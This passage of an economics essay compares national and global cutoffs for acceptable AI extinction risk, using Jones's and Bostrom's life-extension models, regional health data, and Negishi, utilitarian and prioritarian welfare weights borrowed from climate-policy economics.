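Survey answers about small risks are not very reliable. Of the 18 surveys that Robinson and colleagues reviewed, ten tested whether people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk. Only six of the ten found a clear difference, and the difference in payment was often proportionally smaller than the difference in risk reduction. The risks in such surveys are typically around 1 in 10,000, so applying the answers to a 10% chance of extinction means extrapolating to a risk 1,000 times larger.

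## Longer and healthier lives as a reason to accept risk

If higher income were AI's only benefit, the average foreigner would probably accept less AI risk than the average American. But AI might also cure diseases and slow ageing, and longer lives can justify much larger risks than money can. The globally optimal level of risk could even be higher than the nationally optimal level if people abroad gained more years of life than citizens of the country developing the AI.

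### Why longer life justifies more risk than wealth

Jones adds better medicine to his model of a one-off gamble, in which AI raises growth from 2% a year to 10%. He assumes that successful AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. This raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29.0% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. The middle row of the table shows the cutoff his equations give for an AI that halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2%.

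| What successful AI brings | Cutoff when γ = 2 | Cutoff when γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth only | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Half the death rate only | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| Both | 29.0% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, people would accept more than three times as much risk to halve the death rate as they would to get infinite consumption. An extra year of life adds a full year of utility, even for someone whose utility from consumption is already near its ceiling.

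Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. In his simpler model of the dangerous machine, a person's chance of survival depends only on the sum of the yearly risk from AI and the yearly risk from everything else. If AI had a 0.3% chance of killing everyone each year but cut the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each person's yearly risk of death would fall from 1% to 0.8%.

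Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% is enough by itself to produce a cutoff of about 25%. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births. With a death rate of 1%, each future year counts 2% less than the one before, so all future years together are worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of today's welfare. With a death rate of 0.5%, they are worth 1/0.015, or 67 years, so the cutoff is 1 − 50/67, or 25%. Without discounting, the cutoff would be 50%, because life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200.

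Halving death rates doubles life expectancy in Jones's model because people face the same risk of death at every age. A real adult's risk roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it would give a 60-year-old the death rate of a 52-year-old and add about eight years of life. For someone who would otherwise have 40 years left, eight more would justify a risk of up to 17% (1 − 40/48), without discounting. Doubling real life expectancy would require medicine that slows or reverses ageing.

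### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would provide such medicine, and so arrives at a cutoff of about 97%. The 40 years people have left without it is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. The 1,400 years they would have with it is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year (1/0.0007 is about 1,400). In the forum discussion of his paper, Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

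He also considers a more modest success, in which people would have 60 years left instead of 40. The cutoff is then 1 − 40/60, or one third. Even this would be an extraordinary medical advance. If an adult's risk of death doubles every eight years, adding 20 years of life would require cutting death rates by more than 80% at every age.

Better health counts in the model too, because Bostrom multiplies years of life by their quality. If AI added 20 years and made every year twice as good, the cutoff would rise from 33% to 67%. A cure can justify some risk even if it adds no years. If chronic pain makes a year of someone's life worth 80% of a healthy one, a permanent cure would be worth up to a 20% risk of death.

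Bostrom told a critic on the forum that the model is meant to show only that going ahead would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He acknowledges that it ignores how gains are distributed and the possibility that later years are worth less than earlier ones. It also treats the choice as now or never, although most of his paper is about when to go ahead. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than other people but puts this outside the paper's scope, which is the most important omission for comparing national and global cutoffs.

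### What longer lives do to the gap between countries

The two-country example can include longer lives if lifetime welfare is a person's remaining years multiplied by the utility of each year. Suppose again that AI quadruples consumption in the developer country, and that foreigners, who live on $6,000 a year, get a pass-through of 25%. The table gives each side's cutoff for different increases in remaining years, without discounting.

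| Increase in remaining years of life | Developer's cutoff | Foreigners' cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 26.2% | 16.2% |
| 20% | 32.3% | 23.2% |
| 100% | 59.4% | 53.9% |
| 35-fold, as in Bostrom's model | 97.7% | 97.4% |

When both sides get the same increase in remaining years of life, the gap between the national and global optimum shrinks. Doubling everyone's remaining years halves the gap, and a 35-fold increase almost eliminates it. Someone who expects AI to give the whole world very long lives therefore has little reason to think the two optima differ, even if the income gains are very unequal.

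If the increases differ, foreigners may accept more risk than the developer's citizens. In this example, they do if their remaining years grow by a factor at least 14% or so larger than the factor for the developer's citizens. If foreigners' remaining years rise by 20% and those of the developer's citizens don't rise, the cutoff is 23.2% for foreigners and 18.8% for the developer's citizens. If instead the developer's citizens got Bostrom's 1,400 years and foreigners got no extra years, their cutoff would be 97.7% and the foreign cutoff would be 7.8%.

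### Who has the most years to gain?

United Nations projections, tabulated in *All countries* by the French institute for demographic studies (INED), show how much death rates differ between regions.

| | Africa | Europe | Northern America | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 64.4 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 73.8 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 41.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 25.9 |
| Share of people aged 65 and over | 3.8% | 21.4% | 19.0% | 10.6% |
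| Deaths per 1,000 people each year | 7.5 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 7.7 |

Infant deaths show most clearly how many lives poor countries could save. About two million African babies die each year before their first birthday. At Europe's rate, the number would be about 150,000. The difference, more than 1.8 million deaths a year, is about 15% of all deaths in Africa.

Older Africans also have fewer years ahead of them than people of the same age elsewhere. According to *List of world regions by life expectancy*, a Wikipedia table of UN figures, a 15-year-old in eastern Africa can expect to live another 54.8 years. The figure for Northern America must be at least 65, since a newborn there can expect to reach 80. Matching North American death rates would give the eastern African teenager about 19% more remaining years. For someone in eastern Africa on $2,000 a year, with a pass-through of 25%, the cutoff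 would rise from 10% to about 25%, above the developer's 18.8%.

The average foreigner has less to gain, because many foreigners live in countries such as China and Brazil, where people already live fairly long. Raising life expectancy at birth from the world average of 73.8 years to Northern America's 80.1 would be an increase of about 9%, but it would take 14% for the average foreigner's cutoff to match the developer's. So if AI only brought the rest of the world up to North American health, it would close most of the gap between the cutoffs but reverse it only in the poorest regions.

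Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and he uses this to argue that giving priority to the worse off favours earlier AI. He accepts that poor countries have younger populations, but says this only narrows the gap. He cites two studies but gives no figures, and the UN figures suggest he is wrong about the average. The median African is about 19 and the median European about 43. A 19-year-old in eastern Africa can expect roughly another 51 years, and a 43-year-old European fewer than 40. The average African therefore has more years left than the average European, even though people in Africa have fewer years left than Europeans of the same age.

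This makes young populations somewhat more cautious. If AI gave everyone 60 years from today, the European would gain more than 20 years and the African nine. A cure for the diseases of old age would also save more lives per head in Europe at first, because a larger share of its people are old, which is also why its yearly death rate is already higher than Africa's. Africa's largest avoidable losses come from deaths at the beginning of life.

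Nobody knows exactly how many deaths worldwide are avoidable. In *World Health Statistics 2026*, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 61 million people died in 2023, but only about a fifth of those deaths have a usable record of the cause. Nearly a third of countries have never reported causes of death to the WHO.

### Could AI prevent these deaths?

Most of the infants who die in Africa could be saved by treatments that have existed for decades: resuscitation by a midwife at birth, antibiotics for pneumonia, or a packet of sugar and salts that costs less than a dollar and prevents death from diarrhoea. Their communities lack a clinic, a trained nurse, or the money to keep both supplied.

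New medicines have often taken years to reach the people who needed them most. Starting in 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV from a usually fatal disease into a manageable one in rich countries. High prices caused much of the delay elsewhere. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 until an Indian manufacturer offered it for $350 in 2001. Even then, most patients had to wait for donors to pay and for clinics to start prescribing. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs, although millions were ill.

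Vaccines have also reached poor countries later than rich ones. Rich countries began vaccinating against hepatitis B in the early 1980s, but most of the poorest countries did so only after an international fund started paying for it in 2000. By the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The wait can be much shorter when donors plan ahead. American regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, in June 2025, and the first doses reached Zambia and Eswatini that November. Those shipments covered only a small fraction of the people at risk, but they show that a lag of 10 or 20 years is not inevitable for a medicine that is easy to ship and give.

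AI can help most where the main thing lacking is knowledge. Rethink Priorities points to software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis or retinal scans for eye disease, which could bring a specialist's skill to places that have no specialist. In a 2025 trial in Nairobi, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics, tested a tool that warns clinicians of likely mistakes during a visit. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The trial did not find a clear difference in how well patients recovered. These patients had also already reached a clinic with trained staff, electronic records and a pharmacy, and reaching one is the main difficulty for a family in rural Chad.

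Rethink Priorities also expects AI to speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, but doubts that companies will use it on diseases that mainly affect the poor. Neglected tropical diseases account for about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. Faster discovery lowers the cost of finding a malaria drug but doesn't increase the profit from selling it, so governments or charities would have to pay for the research or promise to buy the resulting drugs and vaccines.

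AI could also save lives by raising incomes. With a pass-through of 25%, incomes abroad would rise by 41%, and a government that kept its tax rates the same could spend 41% more on clinics. Richer countries could also give more aid. In the two-country example, the developer's citizens gain about $41 trillion a year, and a tiny fraction of that would transform health care in Africa. But greater wealth alone may not make rich countries more generous. They could already afford to do far more, and they have recently been doing less. In *Fragile progress on global public health under threat*, from the University of Minnesota's public-health news service CIDRAP, a WHO official says that the United States and other wealthy countries have cut their aid and disrupted medical services.

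AI would probably save some of these lives, but this is less certain than AI producing new medicines. A 20% gain in remaining years of life is plausible for the poorest countries if AI makes them much richer or if donors pay for delivery. New drugs and diagnostic software alone would probably achieve only part of that gain.

### Other routes to longer lives

Several of Bostrom's critics on the forum objected that ordinary biomedical research might extend life without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of less powerful and less dangerous AI. Bostrom agreed that faster progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence. But he noted that progress had been slow so far, and that expensive treatments would be hard to spread worldwide.

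The objection matters more if the expected gains are modest. If medicine would give people 50 more years without superintelligence, instead of 40, the cutoff for reaching 60 more years would fall from 33% to 17%. The cutoff for reaching 1,400 more years would barely change.

This point applies especially to poor countries, because so many of their gains require only existing medicine. Life expectancy in low-income countries rose from 62.8 years in 2020 to 64.7 in 2024, according to World Bank data in FRED's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for Low Income Countries*. Part of this rise was recovery from the pandemic. Any further rise that would happen without advanced AI belongs in W0 and lowers the risk worth taking.

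### If the rich get longer lives first

Another forum critic asked why everyone should expect a longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the average person's remaining years would rise from 40 to 40.0005, and the cutoff would be about 1 in 80,000.

A less extreme case shows a weakness in adding up years. If a tenth of humanity got the therapies, the average would rise to 176 years and the cutoff would be 77%. But the other nine-tenths would gain nothing, so each of them should refuse any risk. The enormous gains of a few can outweigh everyone else's lives in the total, unless the planner gives those gains less weight.

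Delayed access lowers the cutoff less than permanent exclusion does. In Bostrom's model, if rejuvenation reached foreigners ten years late, about 22% of them would die before it arrived, but the cutoff would fall only from 97% to 96%. In the modest case, where people could expect 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, the cutoff would fall from 33% to 28%.

Which of these is more likely depends on the treatment. A pill would probably become cheap once other manufacturers could copy it, as HIV drugs did, but a therapy that needs a specialised hospital might stay expensive. The first gene therapies for sickle-cell disease, approved in 2023, cost more than $2 million per patient in the United States, and most people with the disease live in Africa.

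### Do people want to live that long?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom doubts that people's preferences are anything like what Bostrom's calculation implies. He expects that the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks AI developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

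Haggstrom's answer is a guess, not a survey result, and people may find it hard to imagine being healthy at 300. But his point about consent doesn't depend on the guess. On the forum, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by returning to his comparison with surgery, where the patient makes the final decision and an analysis of the odds can inform it. Such an analysis can also inform a vote or a treaty, but it cannot replace one.

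People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He later allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value in health economics, applied to years of life instead of dollars. Applying the same curvature to the simple model without discounting lowers the cutoff from 97% to 93% for 1,400 years, and from 33% to 26% for 60 years. The change is small because this curvature is mild and sets no upper limit on the value of a long life.

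A stronger version of the idea, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that years beyond about 70 add little value. He rejects it, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life past 80 is worth having, but provides little evidence about lives lasting many centuries.

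The full-cup view would change which countries have most to gain. A healthy American of 75 would get little from rejuvenation, while a baby in Chad who would otherwise die of pneumonia would gain almost a whole life. Foreigners' gains would then count for more relative to the developer's, but antibiotics and basic nursing care could save many of these lives without any risk from superintelligence.

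## How a global planner weights people: utilitarian, prioritarian and Negishi weights

When AI benefits some people more than others, the global optimum depends on how much weight the planner gives each person's gain. Economists mostly use one of three rules to set these weights. Under one of them, an American's death would count as much as the deaths of about ten people living on $6,000 a year.

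### What a 1% income gain counts for

An extra 1% of consumption is $400 a year for an average American and $60 for someone living on $6,000.

*Utilitarian* weights count everyone's utility equally, so the welfare weight is 1. The gain in dollars is proportional to consumption, c, and each dollar adds utility in proportion to c^(−γ). The planner therefore counts a 1% gain in proportion to

c × c^(−γ) = c^(1−γ).

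With logarithmic utility, where γ is 1, a 1% gain in consumption adds the same utility at every income, so the $400 and the $60 count equally. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) note in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* that giving up 1% of consumption likewise lowers utility by the same amount for rich and poor people. When γ is 2, a 1% gain counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of American consumption.

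*Negishi* weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, are the inverse of marginal utility, or c^γ. Multiplying c^γ by c^(1−γ) gives c, so a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, and the American's $400 counts nearly seven times as much as the other person's $60.

*Prioritarian* planners give extra weight to people whose lives are going badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the planner's total as the sum of g(w) across people, where w is a person's lifetime welfare and g rises with w but more and more slowly. A 1% income gain counts as c^(1−γ) multiplied by the slope of g, which is steeper for people with worse lives. This is a separate reason for favouring the poor, since a prioritarian would rather give $100 to a poor person than to a rich one even if it did both the same amount of good.

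Prioritarians can disagree about how strongly g should favour the worse off. The encyclopedia gives an example, which Derek Parfit took from Thomas Nagel, of a family that can move to a suburb or to a city. The suburb would give a healthy child a welfare of 25 and a sick sibling 9, while the city would give them 20 and 10. A utilitarian chooses the suburb because the total is higher, and so does a prioritarian who uses the logarithm of welfare for g. A prioritarian who uses −1/w, which favours the worse off more strongly, chooses the city by a narrow margin.

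The table shows how much a 1% income gain counts compared with the same percentage gain for an American. The prioritarian row uses logarithms for both utility and g, and assumes everyone lives equally long.

| Rule | $40,000 a year | $6,000 a year | $2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Utilitarian, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Utilitarian, γ = 2 | 1 | 6.7 | 20 |

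If the person on $2,000 also lived for only 64 years instead of 80, the prioritarian figure would rise from 2 to 2.5.

### Where Negishi weights come from

In 1960 Negishi proved that maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities gives the outcome of a competitive market, as long as the weights make each person spend exactly what they can afford. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes the procedure: guess the weights, see who is over or under budget, and adjust the weights until everyone's budget balances. Richer people end up with larger weights because Negishi's aim was to reproduce what happens when people trade what they already own, not to propose a theory of fairness.

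Climate economists took up Negishi weights in the 1990s, when they began to divide the world into regions. Nordhaus and a colleague used them in RICE, a model that compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. If such a model counts everyone's utility equally and allows transfers, the best policy is to move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal, since each dollar does more good in a poor region. Stanton quotes one group of modellers who feared that climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Negishi weights solve this problem for the modeller, because moving a dollar between regions no longer changes total weighted utility.

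Negishi weights also produce a single carbon price for the whole world, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in dollars (Lang 2025, *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*).

Stanton objects that modellers apply diminishing marginal utility only when it suits them. Their models give less weight to a dollar of damage in 2100 partly because people will be richer by then. The same reasoning would give more weight to a dollar of damage in Niger than in Switzerland, but Negishi weights cancel that extra weight. She also complains that modellers describe Negishi weights in such technical language that few users of the results know they are there.

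Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, point out that a modeller who thinks large transfers are unrealistic doesn't need Negishi weights. The modeller can rule out the transfers directly and still count everyone's utility equally.

Nordhaus's defence is that the weighted sum only simulates a market. Lang reports that Nordhaus and a co-author wrote that they did not see the result as a world planner's allocation of resources. This is reasonable, but it means a Negishi-weighted result does not show what would be best for the world.

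The weights look especially odd when lives are at stake. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth about ten times as many dollars to an average American as to someone with an income of $6,000. If a dollar counts the same for everyone, one American death therefore counts as much as about ten foreign deaths. In the two-country example, Americans are 4% of the people who would die in an extinction, but their deaths would make up 30% of the loss.

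### How much the weights matter in climate policy

Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) studied how income weights affect the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US guidelines issued in November 2023 allowed but did not require federal agencies to use such weights. The suggested curvature was 1.4, which makes a dollar count 2.6 times as much for someone with half the median American income as for someone with the median income.

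These weights raise the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. The increase is roughly four- to tenfold for curvatures between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25-fold at 2. The increase is large because about 90% of the world's people have incomes below the American median, so nearly all damage outside the United States gets extra weight.

If a single curvature parameter sets the aversion to inequality between regions, it also sets how much the calculation discounts harm to richer future generations. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* separates inequality between regions from inequality over time and finds a smaller increase in the social cost of carbon, about 2.5-fold from an American perspective.

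According to *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2009), the weights can even turn a net benefit into a net cost. This could happen if some warming earned Canadian farmers more than it cost farmers in Niger, who needed the money much more. Similarly, suppose AI gave every American an extra $120,000 a year but cost every foreigner $1,000 a year because machines replaced their exports. The world would gain about $33 trillion a year, so a planner who counted only dollars would approve, but a utilitarian planner with logarithmic utility would reject AI even if it were perfectly safe.

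Anthoff and colleagues also found that their estimates differ by a factor of about 100 depending on which region's dollars they use as the standard. Prest and colleagues explain that choosing a standard is like choosing a unit of measurement, and does no harm as long as the same standard applies to costs and benefits. It would be a mistake to compare weighted damage with unweighted costs.

Averages can hide much of the inequality. Anthoff and colleagues report that estimates may more than double when they add up national impacts instead of regional ones. Dennig and colleagues divide each of 12 regions further, into five income groups. They give the example of two people who earn $4,000 and $40,000 and together lose 5% of their income, or $2,200. The poorer person loses $200 if losses are proportional to income, but $2,000, half a year's income, if they are inversely proportional. In their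 model, switching from proportional to inversely proportional losses raises the best carbon price about as much as switching from Nordhaus's assumptions about discounting and inequality to those of the Stern Review, a British government report that called for much faster emissions cuts.

The same applies to AI's benefits. With a pass-through of 25%, foreigners' cutoff is 7.8% if everyone shares the gain. If a tenth of the population gets all of it, the gain in utility is less than half as large and the cutoff falls to 3.8%. So if AI mainly enriches business owners in Lagos or Mumbai, pass-through figures based on national income overstate the risk worth taking.

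Few climate economists use income weights. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined a database of 515 studies that estimate the social cost of carbon and found that fewer than 5% of the papers from 2020 to 2025 used them.

### Why the weights matter less for a shared gamble

The eightfold increase doesn't carry over to AI risk. When an American power company cuts its emissions, Americans pay and most of the people who benefit are poorer, so extra weight on the poor raises the benefits but not the costs. With AI, a farmer in Malawi may gain if it succeeds and die if it causes a catastrophe. Doubling the farmer's weight doubles both the gain and the loss, so the highest risk worth taking for that farmer stays the same. The extra weight changes only how much that cutoff counts in the global average.

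Lang finds the same pattern in climate policy when everyone has to pay the same carbon price. The best price is then a weighted average of the prices nations would choose for themselves. Negishi weights work like "one dollar, one vote", while utilitarian weights work roughly like "one person, one vote". The utilitarian price is therefore higher than the Negishi price only if poorer nations want a higher price than richer ones do.

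In Lang's simulations, utilitarian weights lead to a higher carbon price than Negishi weights, mainly because Africa would suffer most from warming and has the fastest-growing population. Africa's preferred price is more than twice the American one, but the utilitarian price is only about 15% above the Negishi price. If the utilitarian planner can charge more in rich countries and less in poor ones, global emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

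The choice of weights also has a modest effect in the two-country example. With a pass-through of 25%, the developer's cutoff is 18.8%. The global cutoff is 11.4% with Negishi weights, 8.5% with utilitarian weights and 8.3% with the prioritarian weights from the table. The global optimum is therefore well below the national one under every rule. By the earlier formula, weights can reverse this order only when some foreigners would accept more risk than the developer and others would accept less.

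The weights matter much more when one group pays to protect another. If American taxpayers fund safety research, about 96% of the lives they protect are foreign. A planner who counted those lives at their dollar value would recommend far less spending than one who counted everyone's utility equally.

### Priority for the poor, the old and the sick

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours earlier AI. People who are poor, sick or old have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain if AI brings wealth and health. Many of them are also unlikely to survive a long delay. A healthy 20-year-old loses little if superintelligence arrives ten years later and is safer, but a 75-year-old with heart failure will probably be dead by then. A planner who gives such people extra weight should therefore launch AI sooner, and at a higher risk, than one who counts everyone equally.

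Giving priority to the poor justifies more risk only if the benefits reach them. In the two-country example, extra weight on foreigners slightly lowered the global cutoff, because a pass-through of 25% gives them too little to compensate for the risk. Priority for the poor moves the planner's choice toward the level of risk the poor would accept themselves.

The argument about age depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, old people get extra weight and AI should come sooner. If it is having lived only a few years so far, the extra weight goes to young people, who can wait longer. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to count only the years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just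 because they have lived fewer years.

He finds it more plausible to count the total length of a life, which gives the two equal claims. In rich countries this still favours older people, because decades of medical progress will probably let today's children live longer than people who are now about 80. In poor countries many babies die, while those who survive to adulthood can expect much longer lives, so he leaves the answer open.

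The "full cup" view holds that years of life beyond about 70 add little, which favours waiting. On this view, a 75-year-old has little to lose in a catastrophe, while a 20-year-old could lose 50 valuable years. The young would therefore get priority, and a longer wait would make AI safer for them. One can agree with Bostrom that life after 70 is valuable and still think that someone who dies at 20 is much worse off than someone who dies at 80.

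### Priority before or after the outcome is known

Bostrom gives priority to people who are badly off before the gamble. This is *ex ante* prioritarianism, which applies g to each person's expected welfare. A planner could instead give priority to those who end up badly off, and a young person killed in a catastrophe ends up worse off than almost anyone. This approach, *ex post* prioritarianism, applies g to each person's welfare in every possible outcome and then takes the expected value.

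Ex ante prioritarianism doesn't change anyone's own cutoff, because g is higher whenever expected welfare is higher. It only changes how much each person counts. Ex post prioritarianism also lowers each person's cutoff, from 1 − W0/W1 to

1 − g(W0)/g(W1),

if g is zero when welfare is zero. Since g flattens out, g(W0)/g(W1) is closer to 1 than W0/W1 is. If success would raise welfare from 100 to 125, the ordinary cutoff is 20%. With the square root for g, it is 1 − 10/11.2, or about 11%. An ex post prioritarian can therefore reject a gamble that everyone would take.

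However, this formula leaves out the years people have already lived. Prioritarians normally apply g to welfare over a whole life, and a catastrophe doesn't take away the years already lived. If the formula includes those years, people who die in the catastrophe no longer have a welfare of zero, which raises the cutoff. A utilitarian gets the same cutoff either way, because past years cancel out.

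The next table shows how much this matters in the two-country example with full pass-through, assuming everyone has lived for 30 years and has 40 left, with or without AI.

| What the planner adds up | Developer's citizens | Foreigners | Global planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare (utilitarian) | 18.8% | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| Square root of remaining welfare | 9.9% | 13.5% | 13.4% |
| Square root of lifetime welfare | 15.6% | 21.1% | 20.8% |

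Foreigners have a higher cutoff than the developer's citizens in every row, so the global optimum is higher than the national one if the developer's government uses the same rule as the planner. If the government instead maximises its citizens' expected welfare, its cutoff is 18.8%. The global optimum is lower than that if the planner takes the square root of remaining welfare, and higher if it takes the square root of lifetime welfare. The planner can be more cautious than the government, even though foreigners would accept more risk than citizens, because ex post priority makes the planner more cautious about everyone's life.

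Including past years also gives young people lower cutoffs than old people. Suppose that without AI a 10-year-old would live to 60 and a 70-year-old would live to 80, and that successful AI would let both reach 85. The ordinary cutoff is 33% for each, since both would get 50% more remaining years. With the square root of lifetime welfare, the cutoff is 24% for the child and 32% for the 70-year-old.

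Adler and Treich (2015), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, find a similar division in decisions about how much to consume now and leave for an uncertain future. Under standard assumptions, an ex ante prioritarian consumes more now than a utilitarian would, and so leaves less for the future. An ex post prioritarian usually consumes less now than a utilitarian. Concern for the worse off can therefore make a planner either less cautious or more so.

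Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that a planner should sometimes reject a gamble that is good for everyone in expectation. They imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, which gives each a welfare of 0.8. Another would give one child perfect sight, with a welfare of 1, and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the risky medicine gives both a higher expected welfare, 0.825, but one of them is certain to end up badly off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if it would be wrong to choose the risky medicine knowing that Bill would be the one left severely impaired, it is also wrong when nobody knows which child it will be.

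They add that their argument implies nothing when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, as they are in a gamble where AI either benefits everyone or kills everyone. A planner would go ahead if they knew that AI would succeed but not if they knew that it would fail, so no choice is right in both cases. The Adam and Bill example therefore gives no reason to lower the cutoff for extinction risk.

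It does apply if successful AI would harm some people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Suppose AI would make most workers in a country richer but leave a random tenth of them destitute. A planner who would refuse that trade even if AI were perfectly safe would also refuse a catastrophe, and so should reject AI even if every worker would take the gamble.

### Is extinction worse than the deaths it causes?

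Under expected welfare and both forms of prioritarianism, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a random tenth of humanity. But many people find it much worse, an attitude known as *catastrophe aversion*. One reason is that if a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could rebuild, remember the dead and carry on their languages and unfinished work, while extinction would leave nobody to do so. Another is the loss of future generations, though a planner with a person-affecting view would not count it.

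Concern about equality doesn't explain catastrophe aversion, and may even count against it. An egalitarian would prefer a coin toss that gives two children the same fate to one that helps one child at the other's expense. Killing a tenth of humanity creates a terrible inequality between the dead and the living, which extinction does not. Few people would find this reassuring about extinction, so most must fear it more for some other reason.

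Even moderate catastrophe aversion lowers the cutoff substantially. In the two-country example with full pass-through, the utilitarian planner's cutoff is 24.9%. If the planner counts extinction as 43% worse than the same number of separate deaths, the cutoff falls to 18.8%, the same as the developer's. If the planner counts it as twice as bad, the cutoff falls to 14.2%.

But governments and their citizens can be averse to catastrophe too. If the developer also counted extinction as twice as bad, its cutoff would fall to 10.4%, still below the global optimum. Catastrophe aversion is a good reason for everyone to accept less risk, but it makes the global optimum lower than the national one only if foreigners would gain too little even without it, or if the planner is more averse to extinction than the government is.

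### Giving money instead of taking the risk

A planner who could move money between countries could make the poorest people richer without AI. Doubling the consumption of a billion people who live on $2,000 a year would cost $2 trillion a year. That is less than 4% of the world's consumption in the two-country example, and it carries no risk of extinction. Raising these people's incomes is therefore a weak reason for such a planner to accept a risk of extinction from AI.

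Redistribution would do less for the average foreigner, because the world as a whole is not very rich. Sharing all consumption equally in the two-country example would give everyone about $7,400 a year. Americans would lose more than four-fifths of their consumption, while foreigners would gain only 24%. Raising everyone to American living standards would require much more production, which AI might provide.

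The power to redistribute can also make a planner accept more risk, because the planner could share AI's gains as well as today's income. The table compares the global cutoff without transfers with the cutoff when the planner shares all consumption equally, with or without AI. It uses logarithmic utility and assumes that transfers don't discourage anyone from working.

| Pass-through before transfers | Global cutoff without transfers | Global cutoff with equal sharing |
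|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% | 10.8% |
| 25% | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| 100% | 24.9% | 24.3% |

If AI's gains would otherwise stay mostly in the developer country, sharing them makes AI worth much more to the world. If the gains would reach everyone anyway, the power to redistribute slightly lowers the cutoff, because redistribution would make people abroad better off even without AI.

Equal sharing on this scale will not happen. Dennig and colleagues asked how much redistribution would remove the need for the extra climate effort in their results when rich and poor people within each region suffer equal dollar losses. Every region would need a 65% tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts to everyone. No amount of transfers from the four richest regions to the other eight was enough. But some redistribution is possible, as Stanton points out that rich countries already give grants,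 loans and debt relief.

The planner should therefore count the transfers that are likely to happen, with and without AI, instead of assuming either no transfers or complete equality. A rich country that says it is taking risks for the sake of the world's poor can strengthen its case simply by committing in advance to share the gains. Their poverty means they could gain a lot from AI, but without such a commitment it doesn't show that they will.

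## Discounting, future generations and the option to wait

A promise to share AI's gains is worth little to people who will die before the gains arrive. The globally optimal level of AI risk therefore depends on when benefits and harms occur and how heavily the planner discounts later ones.

Discounting alone does not separate the national optimum from the global one. If AI raised everyone's welfare by a fixed percentage from the first day, the discount rate would multiply W0 and W1 by the same factor and drop out of the cutoff. If the gains built up gradually, a different rate would change the cutoffs, but usually in the same direction at home and abroad. Discounting does create a gap if foreigners get the benefits later than the developer's citizens, because the delay reduces the present value of their benefits but not of their losses from an immediate catastrophe. In the two-country example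 with full pass-through and a ten-year lag, foreigners would accept more risk than the developer's citizens at discount rates below about 3.8%, and less at higher rates.

A government can also choose a different level of risk from the planner if it discounts the future more heavily. Heavier discounting could lead it to take less risk, because growth takes decades to make people rich, and a government that cares little about 2060 has less reason to take risks to be richer by then.

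### Why patience can push either way

Jones finds that caring more about the future can make a planner much more cautious or much bolder. He considers an AI that would bring infinite consumption immediately, with γ at 2. Lowering the discount rate cuts the highest risk the planner would accept from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves them.

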